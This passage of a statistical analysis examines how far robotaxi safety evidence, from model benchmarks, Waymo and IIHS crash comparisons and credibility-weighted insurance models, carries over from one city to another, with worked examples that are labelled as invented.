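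*Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a model that learns to identify complex traffic scenes. The model did better on an unfamiliar dataset after training on 63,000 scenarios from varied places than after training on 200,000 from one area. However, identifying scenes is a far simpler task than driving.

The Pittsburgh experiment also suggests that the amount of training data isn't decisive, since removing Pittsburgh cut the training scenes by 9 per cent but changed scores in the other cities by less than a point. Training on a variety of cities doesn't guarantee good results in a new one either, as the planner fine-tuned on three nuPlan cities shows.

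Some of the evidence on very large models comes from developers. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Wayve, a British developer, on drives in 500 cities. They interpret the report to mean that a large model can drive in a new city without local training if the city is similar enough to those in its training data, but still needs local demonstrations where traffic is clearly different. If so, scale widens the range of cities a model can handle, but someone still has to judge whether a new city falls within that range.

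### Component scores and crash rates

A large drop in a component's score may have little effect on crashes. If the detector's box for the car ahead is a metre too short at the far end, the distance to that car's rear bumper is still correct. The detector may also correct an error in the next frame, and the planner may keep enough distance to avoid a crash anyway. A path error of one metre may only mean that the car braked slightly later than the human driver did, but it could also put the car in the oncoming lane.

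Open-loop collision rates are not crash rates. If 0.45 per cent of three-second paths really ended in a collision, the car would crash about every ten minutes. In practice, the car would choose a new path many times in those three seconds, and other drivers would react.

To estimate crash rates from component errors, an analyst has to know how often each kind of error leads to a crash. The numbers in this example are invented.

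| Error | Encounters per million miles | Error rate at home | Error rate away | Chance of a crash per error | Extra crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box too short for a parked car | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20% | 1 in 10 million | 0.018 |
| Pedestrian stepping out, detected late | 200 | 5% | 15% | 1 in 20 | 1.0 |

The detector makes 180,000 additional errors on parked cars, which cause almost no crashes, and 20 on pedestrians, which add one crash per million miles. Without the additional parked-car errors, the overall error rate would have risen by just 0.002 percentage points, and the detector would have seemed to work equally well in both cities.

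In some of the experiments, averages hid a problem. Fang and colleagues picked out the Singapore scenes in which road users interact strongly. These scenes made up less than 5 per cent of the test data. Before adaptation, the Boston model's path error in them was 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts, but its collision rate was 1.15 per cent, more than twice the rate in the worst district. The exact collision rate is unreliable, since it fell to 0.19 per cent when the researchers artificially altered the brightness of the images, a change that should do little to make driving safer. Even so, path error alone would have made these scenes look easier than average.

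Training on more data can reduce a model's average error without helping in the hardest cases. With pooled data, the larger prediction model's overall error on nuScenes fell by a fifth, but its error on the least predictable movements barely changed, from 4.25 to 4.20. Its error on right-hand U-turns fell much more, from 8.13 to 2.98. Before the data were pooled, the overall error of 2.86 did not show how poor the U-turn forecasts were.

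A company could reduce this problem by reporting scores separately for each district, type of road user and manoeuvre. It would then need enough local recordings of the rare cases, which are the hardest to collect.

### What adaptation does to the earlier evidence

Software can perform poorly in a new city even if, as assumed, it is the same mechanism everywhere. A detector trained in Karlsruhe processes a given scan the same way in Phoenix, but it makes more mistakes there because the cars are longer. Car length is one of the unrecorded causes that can make a stratum such as "dry, day" too coarse.

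Adapting the software changes the mechanism. Li and colleagues also took a planner with a specialised version for each of four sites and tested it at three other places in Japan. Choosing the best existing version for each scene, with hindsight, reduced the average sideways error by only 0.9 metres. Fine-tuning on 20 scenes from one of the new places reduced the error from 12.4 to 6.9 metres across all three. These scenes contained no other road users, so we can't tell from them whether collisions became rarer.

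Fine-tuning without safeguards raised the planner's total error across the four original sites by 17 to 38 metres. Mixing 200 of the old scenes into the training limited the rise to about 0.9 metres.

If a company fine-tunes its software for City B, its crash record in City A comes from a different version. The car's action then needs a selection node, because the software that chooses it differs between the cities. The company has to show that the new version handles the old situations at least as well as the old version did. It can start by running both versions on the City A recordings and examining every encounter where they act differently. A car that keeps adjusting its own parameters while it drives has no fixed version to compare.

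## Crash rates compared with human drivers in each city

Most public claims about robotaxi safety compare the cars with human drivers. In June 2026, for example, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, which means its injury crash rate was about 0.18 times the human benchmark. If this ratio were the same everywhere, an analyst could forecast Waymo's rate in any city by multiplying the human rate there by 0.18.

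### When a ratio carries over

In the invented example with three strata, suppose that human drivers in both cities have 5 crashes per million miles on dry days, 10 on dry nights and 12 in rain.

| Stratum | ADS rate | Human rate | Ratio | Share of City A's human crashes | Share of City B's human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 2 | 5 | 0.40 | 53% | 27% |
| Dry, night | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 38% | 30% |
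| Rain | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 9% | 43% |

With the mileage shares given earlier, the ADS has 2.8 crashes per million miles in City A and human drivers have 6.6, so the ADS's rate is 58 per cent lower. In City B, the ADS has 4.3 and human drivers have 8.35, so the ADS's rate is 49 per cent lower. The ADS's advantage is smaller in City B even though no mechanism differs between the cities.

To see why, let w be a stratum's share of miles, a the ADS rate and h the human rate. The overall ratio is

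Σ_z w_z a_z / Σ_z w_z h_z = Σ_z (share of human crashes in z) × (a_z / h_z)

The overall ratio is therefore an average of the stratum ratios, weighted by each stratum's share of the target city's human crashes. Rain, where the ADS has its smallest advantage, accounts for 9 per cent of human crashes in City A and 43 per cent in City B. An analyst who weighted the stratum ratios by miles instead would get 0.48 for City B and claim 52 per cent fewer crashes instead of 49.

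If the ratio of self-driving to human crash rates is the same in every stratum, such as rain or dry weather, it carries over to a new city regardless of how common each stratum is there. Otherwise, the analyst needs stratum ratios that hold in the new city and the share of human drivers' crashes there that fall in each stratum. Police reports usually record weather and light, so these shares are often easier to find than the number of miles people drive in rain.

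The ratio of the ADS's crash rate to the human rate can also carry over when neither rate does. In an earlier variation, the behaviour of City B's drivers raised the ADS's rain rate from 8 to 12, so its true overall rate was 5.5 instead of the forecast 4.3. If the same behaviour raises the human rain rate in proportion, from 12 to 18, the ratio in rain is still 0.67, and City B's overall human rate is 10.15. The analyst weights the ratios by City B's human crashes to get an overall ratio of 0.54, then multiplies it by 10.15 to reach the correct 5.5.

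This works only if the change affects both kinds of driver by the same factor. If the human rain rate rose only to 15, the same calculation would give 4.9, which is too low. The analyst now assumes that a ratio, rather than a rate, stays constant, and has to defend that with evidence about City B.

### Matching the human benchmark

The formula assumes that the ADS and human drivers cover the same mix of miles. They don't, so researchers adjust the benchmark to resemble the fleet's driving. The two main sources of published results by city adjust it differently. They are Waymo's safety data hub, which the company updates regularly, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

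| | Waymo's data hub | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Area for human crashes | Counties where Waymo operates | The whole urbanized area |
| Roads | Surface streets | All except interstates and freeways |
| Human-driven vehicles | Passenger vehicles | All vehicles |
| Adjustment for where the fleet drives | Yes | No |
| Adjustment for time of day | No | No |
| Treatment of unreported crashes | Raises the human injury rate | Leaves out ADS crashes that a person would not have reported |

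Waymo's researchers developed the police-reported benchmarks in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues). They later added freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues), but the data hub still covers only surface streets.

The adjustment for place comes from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), which divides a city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of the fleet's miles driven there. In an invented example, humans crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 3 times in the suburbs, and drive 20 per cent of their miles downtown, so the city's human rate is 4. If a robotaxi fleet drives 60 per cent of its miles downtown, its benchmark is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. A fleet rate of 2.4 crashes per million miles is then 60 per cent below the benchmark,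 but 40 per cent below the unadjusted city rate.

The adjusted figure is fairer to the fleet, but it reflects crash rates on the streets where the fleet drives. A company that starts in the suburbs of its next city can't assume that a ratio from downtown streets will apply there.

Time of day is harder to match. Waymo says that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but that the available human mileage is an annual average that can't be divided by hour. In the IIHS data, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This may mean that robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do. If so, a benchmark for the whole day is too low and understates the robotaxis' advantage.

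The human crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles, since a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two vehicles. In 2022, US drivers traveled 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An ADS fleet counts each of its own vehicles in a crash, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the ADS crash rate look almost twice as high relative to the human rate.

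The benchmark also depends on which human drivers it includes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco, who do similar work on similar streets. It found that automated cars with a safety operator had a crash rate close to that of human drivers. Waymo and IIHS use all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Their comparison shows what happens when robotaxis replace average driving, but a crash rate below that average doesn't show that the ADS drives as well as a careful person could.

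### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from IIHS, universities, insurers and the automated-vehicle industry met for two days to agree on good practice for these comparisons (IIHS, *Researchers collaborate on best practices for automation research*, 2024). *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out their recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE).

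Under the checklist, researchers should match crash outcomes and mileage, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions. They should also reconcile the different rules under which humans and ADS operators report crashes, and state results as crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. For example, one ADS drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 per cent fewer.

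The lead author works for Waymo, and the co-authors include employees of IIHS, the robotaxi company Cruise and the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo says its published comparisons follow the checklist. A study that follows it is easier to judge but still lacks data that nobody collects, such as how many miles people drive at each hour of the day.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that an operator has the most complete records of its own fleet but also an interest in the result. IIHS is independent, but it had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the operators, because no public body collects better data.

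### Crashes missing from police records

Federal rules require operators of self-driving cars to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported. Waymo therefore divides the police-recorded injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47 per cent. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

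The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between places. In an invented example, humans in each of two cities actually have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the ADS has 1, which is 75 per cent fewer. Police record 80 per cent of the human crashes in the first city and 55 per cent in the second.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
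| Recorded human rate | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| After dividing by 0.68 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Apparent reduction | 79% | 69% |

The ADS seems to do better in the first city only because police there record more crashes. In the diagram for Phoenix and Boston, the crash report variable "perhaps" needed a selection node. A comparison with human drivers needs that node whenever reporting may differ between the cities, even if crashes happen the same way in both.

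States also set different legal thresholds for reporting crashes. Drivers have to report property damage above $300 in Arizona and above $1,000 in California and Texas. Phoenix's human benchmark may therefore include minor crashes that drivers in Los Angeles would not report to the police.

The reporting rules for operators have also changed. Until June 2025, operators had to report any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside as it entered a parking lot. The federal order now has damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, so a fall in reported minor crashes between 2024 and 2026 would be partly due to the new rules. Injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable to compare, because operators had to report them throughout.

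### Waymo's results by city

The latest data from Waymo cover 271.3 million rider-only miles through the end of June 2026. The table shows the rate, per million miles, of crashes in which any road user had a reported injury, however slight. The intervals are calculated from the published rates and miles, assuming that crashes are independent events and that the benchmark is exact.

| City | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Fewer injury crashes | 95% interval |
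|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 62–78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 87–93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 55–74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 74–95% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

In every city, the interval excludes a rate equal to the benchmark by a wide margin. San Francisco's interval does not overlap with those of Phoenix or Los Angeles, so the ratio differs between cities by more than chance would explain.

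The overall reduction of 82 per cent mostly reflects San Francisco, because the average weights each city by the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over these miles, 54 per cent of them in San Francisco. The reduction for Phoenix and Los Angeles together is 68 per cent.

There are far fewer data on serious injuries. Waymo counts a crash in this category if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death. Overall, it had 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95 per cent. Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta each had none, so Waymo lists a reduction of 100 per cent for all three. But the benchmarks imply that human drivers would have had only about 10, 3.6 and 1.9 such crashes in those cities. By the rule of three, zero crashes are compatible with a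 true rate of up to 30 per cent of the human rate in Los Angeles, 84 per cent in Austin and about 160 per cent in Atlanta, so the Atlanta data can't rule out a higher rate than that of human drivers.

For crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, the reductions are 77 per cent in Phoenix and Los Angeles, 84 per cent in San Francisco, 90 per cent in Austin and 92 per cent in Atlanta. These figures vary less than the injury results and don't depend on whether anyone was in the robotaxi.

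Waymo employees have published earlier results in peer-reviewed papers, using the company's mileage and its federal crash reports. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023. Waymo's summary of the paper gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 per cent. Later papers quote a reduction of 80 per cent from the same study. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

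Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25.3 million miles in four cities. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver aids, so the age and equipment of the human-driven cars would explain little of Waymo's advantage.

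### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports on all companies' Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and removing those that were off public roads, under manual control or not really crashes left 736. City crash rates calculated from the raw federal files include all of these minor incidents.

The three researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They counted the 22 per cent for which they answered yes or maybe. Of these incidents, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate rates for other companies.

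| City | Million miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 66–84% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 4–58% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 37–89% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more | 87% fewer to 3.7 times as many |
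| Total | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer | 60–75% fewer |

The city intervals are calculated from the published counts, with the human rate treated as exact. The interval for the total is the researchers' own. Austin had two crashes, too few to show whether the cars crash more or less often than human drivers. San Francisco's interval only just excludes a crash rate equal to that of human drivers.

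The 68 per cent reduction is the headline figure in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It compares Waymo's average crash rate over its own miles with the human average over human miles, and the two sets of miles are spread differently across the cities. San Francisco accounts for 32 per cent of Waymo's miles but 12 per cent of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives a reduction of 67 per cent, so the mismatch makes little difference here.

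The result depends more on the researchers' judgement of which crashes a person would report. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard to the same kind of reports. The model classed 26.8 per cent as reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent for Teoh and colleagues. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, from 64 to about 79, the overall reduction would be about 61 per cent.

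### Why the studies disagree about San Francisco

San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's data and the smallest in the IIHS study, apart from Austin, which had two crashes. This is partly because Waymo's figure covers only injuries, while the IIHS figure covers all police-reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues report rates that imply reductions of 81 per cent in Phoenix, 76 per cent in San Francisco and 77 per cent in Los Angeles. These reductions are similar, but they are based on only 7, 5 and 2 Waymo crashes.

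The human benchmarks explain more. The table gives human injury crashes per million miles. The middle column shows the IIHS figures adjusted with Waymo's correction for under-reporting.

| City | IIHS benchmark | IIHS benchmark divided by 0.68 | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

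The benchmarks from Waymo and from Teoh and colleagues agree closely for Phoenix and Los Angeles, which must be partly luck, since they cover different years and areas. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 3.6 times as high as the other. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city during their study period. Waymo's benchmark also gives extra weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

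Comparing Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 with a human benchmark of 1.87 instead of 6.71 gives a reduction of 64 per cent instead of 90, close to the 65 per cent in Los Angeles. So the reduction looks fairly stable across these cities if San Francisco's benchmark is 1.87, but not if it is 6.71.

Waymo's benchmark is better for measuring its effect in San Francisco, because it represents the streets where the cars drive. But it relies on estimates of how many miles humans drive in each small area, and if those are too low for the busiest districts, the benchmark is too high. Waymo publishes the crash counts and mileage for each area, so other researchers could test how much of the gap comes from the choice of region and how much from the weighting.

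Under-reporting alone is unlikely to explain the difference between Waymo's results for San Francisco and Los Angeles. Even if police in San Francisco recorded every injury crash, police in Los Angeles would have to miss more than 70 per cent for the true ratios to be equal.

### Differences by type of crash

The weighting formula also applies to crash types. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are 96 per cent below the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48 per cent below it. At the benchmark rates, human drivers would have had 404 of these intersection crashes and 169 front-to-rear crashes over the same distance. In a city where those two numbers were reversed, the overall reduction would be 71 per cent instead of 82, even if the percentage reduction for each type stayed the same. An analyst can find the target city's mix of crash types in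 police records.

Jang compared the share of crashes belonging to each type in 828 ADS incidents from 2021 to 2024 and in a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers. This comparison does not require mileage, so Jang could include all operators. Jang used a language model to sort the ADS incidents into the categories used for human crashes, and repeated the comparison under several definitions of a reportable crash.

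Two differences held under all of them. In driverless operation, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share involving only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because Jang could check the model's coding of those crashes against other fields in the federal reports.

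In rear-end crashes, the ADS hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. Teoh and colleagues found a similar ratio for Waymo, which struck another vehicle in 2 such crashes and was struck in 13. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, since each rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle. An ADS that brakes abruptly could also produce this pattern by causing others to run into it. However, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of being struck was 40 per cent below the human rate, although the interval just includes no difference.

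Jang's study can't show whether an ADS crashes more or less often than humans, and it doesn't compare cities. At least 79 per cent of its driverless incidents involved Waymo. The study does help explain the injury figures. Nobody was in the robotaxi in half of the driverless crashes, and Jang attributes about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in injury severity between ADS and human crashes to empty cars. If robotaxis in a new city carried passengers for more of their miles, their injury rate could rise even if they drove the same way.

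### Forecasting another city

One way to test whether the ratio of Waymo's injury crashes to the human benchmark carries over is to predict the crashes in one of its five cities from the combined ratio in the other four. Multiplying that ratio by the benchmark for Los Angeles predicts 24 injury crashes there, but Waymo had 58. For San Francisco, the same method predicts 150, but Waymo had 55.

Multiplying the other cities' crash rate by the local mileage gives more accurate predictions, 41 crashes for Los Angeles and 56 for San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies between cities by a factor of 1.7, while the human benchmark varies by a factor of 3.4. Perhaps many of the local conditions that raise human crash rates have little effect on the ADS. The San Francisco benchmark could also be too high. Either way, these five cities offer little support for multiplying a single ratio by a new city's human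 rate. Breaking the ratios down by crash type or district might work better, and Waymo provides data for both.

A new city may also have conditions that none of the five had. Waymo notes that neither its record nor the benchmark includes appreciable snowfall. Humans crash in snow in Boston, so the snow stratum would have a weight there, but without snow data there would be no ratio to apply it to.

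The newest cities have the fewest published results. The data hub shows results only for cities where Waymo has driven enough miles. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta out for this reason in September 2025, and the city first appeared in the comparison in June 2026. Most of the cities where Waymo now operates are still missing.

Changes in the software and the service area complicate comparisons over time. The data hub combines all releases and vehicle types. In the four cities with figures for both June 2026 and six months earlier, more than a third of all miles driven by June 2026 came in those six months, so recent versions strongly affect the average. But the version Waymo uses to launch in a new city may be newer still, and Waymo decides whether that version is ready based on its tests of each release, not on these statistics.

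In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. Better software, a different mix of streets or chance could explain the fall, since the rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes in Los Angeles was 62 per cent in the data to March 2026 and 65 per cent in the data to June 2026. In San Francisco it was 90 per cent in both. The two datasets share about four-fifths of their miles, so this stability is weaker evidence than it would be if they were separate.

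## Statistical pooling of experience from several cities

A selection diagram shows where two cities may differ but not by how much. In statistical pooling, the analyst estimates how much crash rates have varied among the cities where a fleet already drives, and assumes that the next city will differ from them to a similar degree. Miles driven in the earlier cities then count in part toward the safety evidence for the next one, instead of in full or not at all.

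### Credibility weights

Insurers often have to set a price before a new customer has had any accidents. They call their method credibility theory. For a fleet that drives in several cities, the estimate for each one is

estimate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average rate over all cities)

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the number of miles the fleet has driven in the city. K is the typical variance of the rate within a city, per million miles, divided by the variance between cities. If cities differ greatly, K is small and a city's own record gets more weight.

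Austin shows why a small record needs this treatment. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles there, nearly three times its overall rate of 1.28, but the Austin figure was based on two crashes in 0.6 million miles. If K were 5 million miles (an invented value), Austin's own rate would have a weight of 0.1, and the estimate for the city would be about 1.5 crashes per million miles. By June 2026, Austin had the lowest injury crash rate of the five cities for which Waymo publishes results. The IIHS rate measures something different from injury crashes, but its high early value in Austin was probably due to chance.

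### A model of federal crash reports

Jang applied the method to Waymo in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, to help insurers set a price in cities where the fleet has no record. The model has two parts:

N ~ Poisson(λ × E)

log λ = β₀ + βx + α + γ + δ

In the first line, the number of crashes, N, is a random count whose average is the crash rate λ times the miles driven, E. In the second line, β₀ is a baseline and x stands for six measured features: the share of arterial roads, the density of junctions, the share of junctions with signals, rain, fog, and night driving. α, γ and δ are the effects of the city, the software version and the combination of the two. All the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, so each one multiplies the rate; for example, an α of 0.1 raises it by about 10 per cent.

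Jang assumes that the city effects come from a normal distribution centred on zero, and estimates its spread from the data. In the simplest version the cities are *exchangeable*, which means that before seeing any crashes the analyst has no reason to expect a higher α in one city than in another. This assumption replaces the selection diagram. It allows every mechanism to differ between cities, but whatever the features leave unexplained in the next city must be about as large as in the cities so far. That is doubtful if an operator opens the easiest cities first. Waymo's published record, for example, includes no appreciable snow.

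The data are 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal government from June 2025 to April 2026. Most such crashes are minor. About 10.7 per cent of those from June 2025 to May 2026 caused any injury, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. In Waymo's figures for all years, 41 per cent of collisions that did not involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

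| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight Z | Blended estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.1 |
| All four | 648 | 116.0 | 5.59 | | |

These weights imply that K, the mileage at which a city's own record gets half the weight, is about 56 million miles. That seems high, because with 74 crashes, chance alone makes Austin's rate uncertain by only about a quarter.

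K is large because Jang estimated the variance within a city from differences between software versions and between quarters. An appendix to the paper derives another weight, N / (N + 1/τ²), where τ is the spread of the city effects. This formula allows only for chance variation in the crash counts. With the paper's estimate of τ, 0.38, the weights for the same four cities are 0.91 to 0.97.

The low weights are right if crash rates really change that much between versions or quarters, because a past rate is then a poor guide to the next one. But Jang does not explain how the miles were divided between versions, only how they were divided between cities. Any error in dividing the miles between versions would look like variation within a city and lower the weights.

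### Miles in each city

Federal crash reports contain no mileage, so Jang estimated the total from Waymo's published milestones and divided it among cities by their share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. This method assigns too many recent miles to Phoenix, one of the oldest markets, and too few to Los Angeles and Austin, where the fleet grew later.

Subtracting published totals gives Waymo's mileage in each city for nine months in the middle of Jang's period. EVMagz reported the totals up to June 2025, and Waymo reported them up to March 2026.

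| City | Jang's miles (millions) | Miles from published totals (millions) | Jang's rate | Recalculated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 37.2 | 6.98 | 6.8 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 34.2 | 2.90 | 3.9 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 35.4 | 7.23 | 5.3 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 12.6 | 10.15 | 5.9 |

The recalculated rates are upper limits, because the crash reports cover up to two months more than the mileage data. They range from 3.9 to 6.8 instead of from 2.9 to 10.2, and Austin no longer stands out. Jang gives a range of 100 to 130 million for the total mileage but none for the cities' shares, which matter more here. The true differences between cities are probably much smaller than those in the data used to fit the model.

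### Measuring how similar two cities are

An insurer might expect San Francisco to be a better guide to Boston than Phoenix is. Jang's second version of the model therefore replaces the assumption that cities are exchangeable with a measure of how similar they are.

Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 hexagons about 460 metres across. Each has a list of features, such as road lengths, junctions, population density, the way people commute, land use and past fatal crashes. A small neural network converts each list into 32 numbers. In training, it learned to give similar numbers to hexagons where human drivers crash about equally often. A city's position is the average over its hexagons, and the similarity of two cities is

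S = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between their positions. Jang set the scale ℓ so that the median similarity was 0.5. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, Miami and San Francisco 0.80, and Denver 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix.

If only one city had a record, the expected effect in the new city would be the known city's effect multiplied by the similarity S, and the remaining variance would be σ²(1 − S²), where σ is the overall spread of city effects. The two effects are therefore equal when S is 1, and the known city's record is uninformative when S is 0. At a similarity of 0.87, the remaining spread is about half of σ. With several known cities, the model combines their records in the same way and allows for overlap between similar cities.

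How well such a similarity measure works depends on the features it uses. In Jang's data, Austin and Phoenix are the most similar pair of deployed cities, with a score of 0.91, yet Austin has the highest crash rate and Phoenix the lowest. Even with the recalculated mileage, Austin's rate is 50% higher than Phoenix's.

None of the similarity features describes weather, so Boston's snow doesn't reduce its similarity to San Francisco. The model's separate weather features cover only rain and fog. The network learned from human drivers' crashes, and human crash rates vary between cities in a different pattern from Waymo's. Jang acknowledges that the measure may miss risks specific to an ADS, such as those around construction zones or emergency vehicles.

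### Predicting a city left out of the data

To test the models, Jang fitted each one to data from three cities and used it to predict the number of crashes in the fourth. The score is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual number of crashes, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total score over four cities |
|---|---|
| One common rate | −133.2 |
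| Exchangeable cities | −28.2 |
| Similarity by distance between raw features | −30.2 |
| Similarity by human crash rate | −29.6 |
| Learned similarity | −30.2 |

The learned measure did slightly worse than treating the cities as exchangeable. A gap of 2 points means that exchangeability made the observed counts about seven times as probable as the learned measure did, but the ranking of the four lower-scoring models changed when Jang repeated the random sampling used to fit them. So the test shows no benefit from using similarity, and no clear harm.

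The common rate scored badly mainly because of Phoenix, which accounts for −87 of its total score of −133. With Jang's mileage, the rate in the other three cities predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134. With the mileage from published totals, it predicts 206, and the total score improves to about −43. Comparing the other models on the same mileage would require refitting them. Still, much of the apparent advantage of partial pooling comes from how the miles were split among the cities.

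The models with city effects also have an advantage that has little to do with their accuracy. They allow for a wide range of rates in an unseen city, so they are penalized less for a surprising count than a model that assumes every city has the same rate. Acknowledging that uncertainty is useful to a company deciding whether to launch, but it doesn't narrow the forecast.

Jang used simulation to test whether four cities could have revealed a benefit from the learned similarity measure. Crash rates in the simulated data followed the learned similarities, yet about a quarter of the four-city tests with 648 crashes showed no advantage over treating the cities as exchangeable. More crashes from the same four cities would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four city effects. An analyst would need about twelve cities, with 40 crashes in each, to detect an advantage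 over the simpler feature distance in 80 per cent of tests.

The estimate that twelve cities are needed assumes, but does not show, that the learned similarities are correct. Waymo already operates in more than twelve cities, but its safety data cover only five. Including the others would require published mileage for them.

### Forecasts for Miami, Boston and Denver

Jang also forecast crash rates for three cities outside the data. All three medians are far below the lowest rate observed anywhere, Phoenix's 2.90.

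| City | Most similar city | Median forecast per million miles | 95% interval | Median with the version effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 | 4.2 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 | 7.2 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 | 6.0 |

Denver's interval is the narrowest, but it excludes both the four-city average of 5.59 and the rate in Austin, the city most similar to Denver.

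The published forecasts are low because the appendix's formula for a new city, λ = exp(β₀ + βx + α), omits the effect of the software version. The estimated baseline β₀ is 0.02, equivalent to about one crash per million miles. The version that appears in about 99 per cent of the crash records has an effect of 1.81, which multiplies the rate by e^1.81 ≈ 6.1. The forecasts therefore apply to an imaginary version midway between the three in the data. A forecast for the software that Waymo was mostly using would need to be multiplied by about 6.1.

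The last column does this and gives approximate medians of 4.2 to 7.2, within the range of the observed cities. The intervals can't be multiplied in the same way, because the model's errors in β₀ and in the version effect tend to offset each other.

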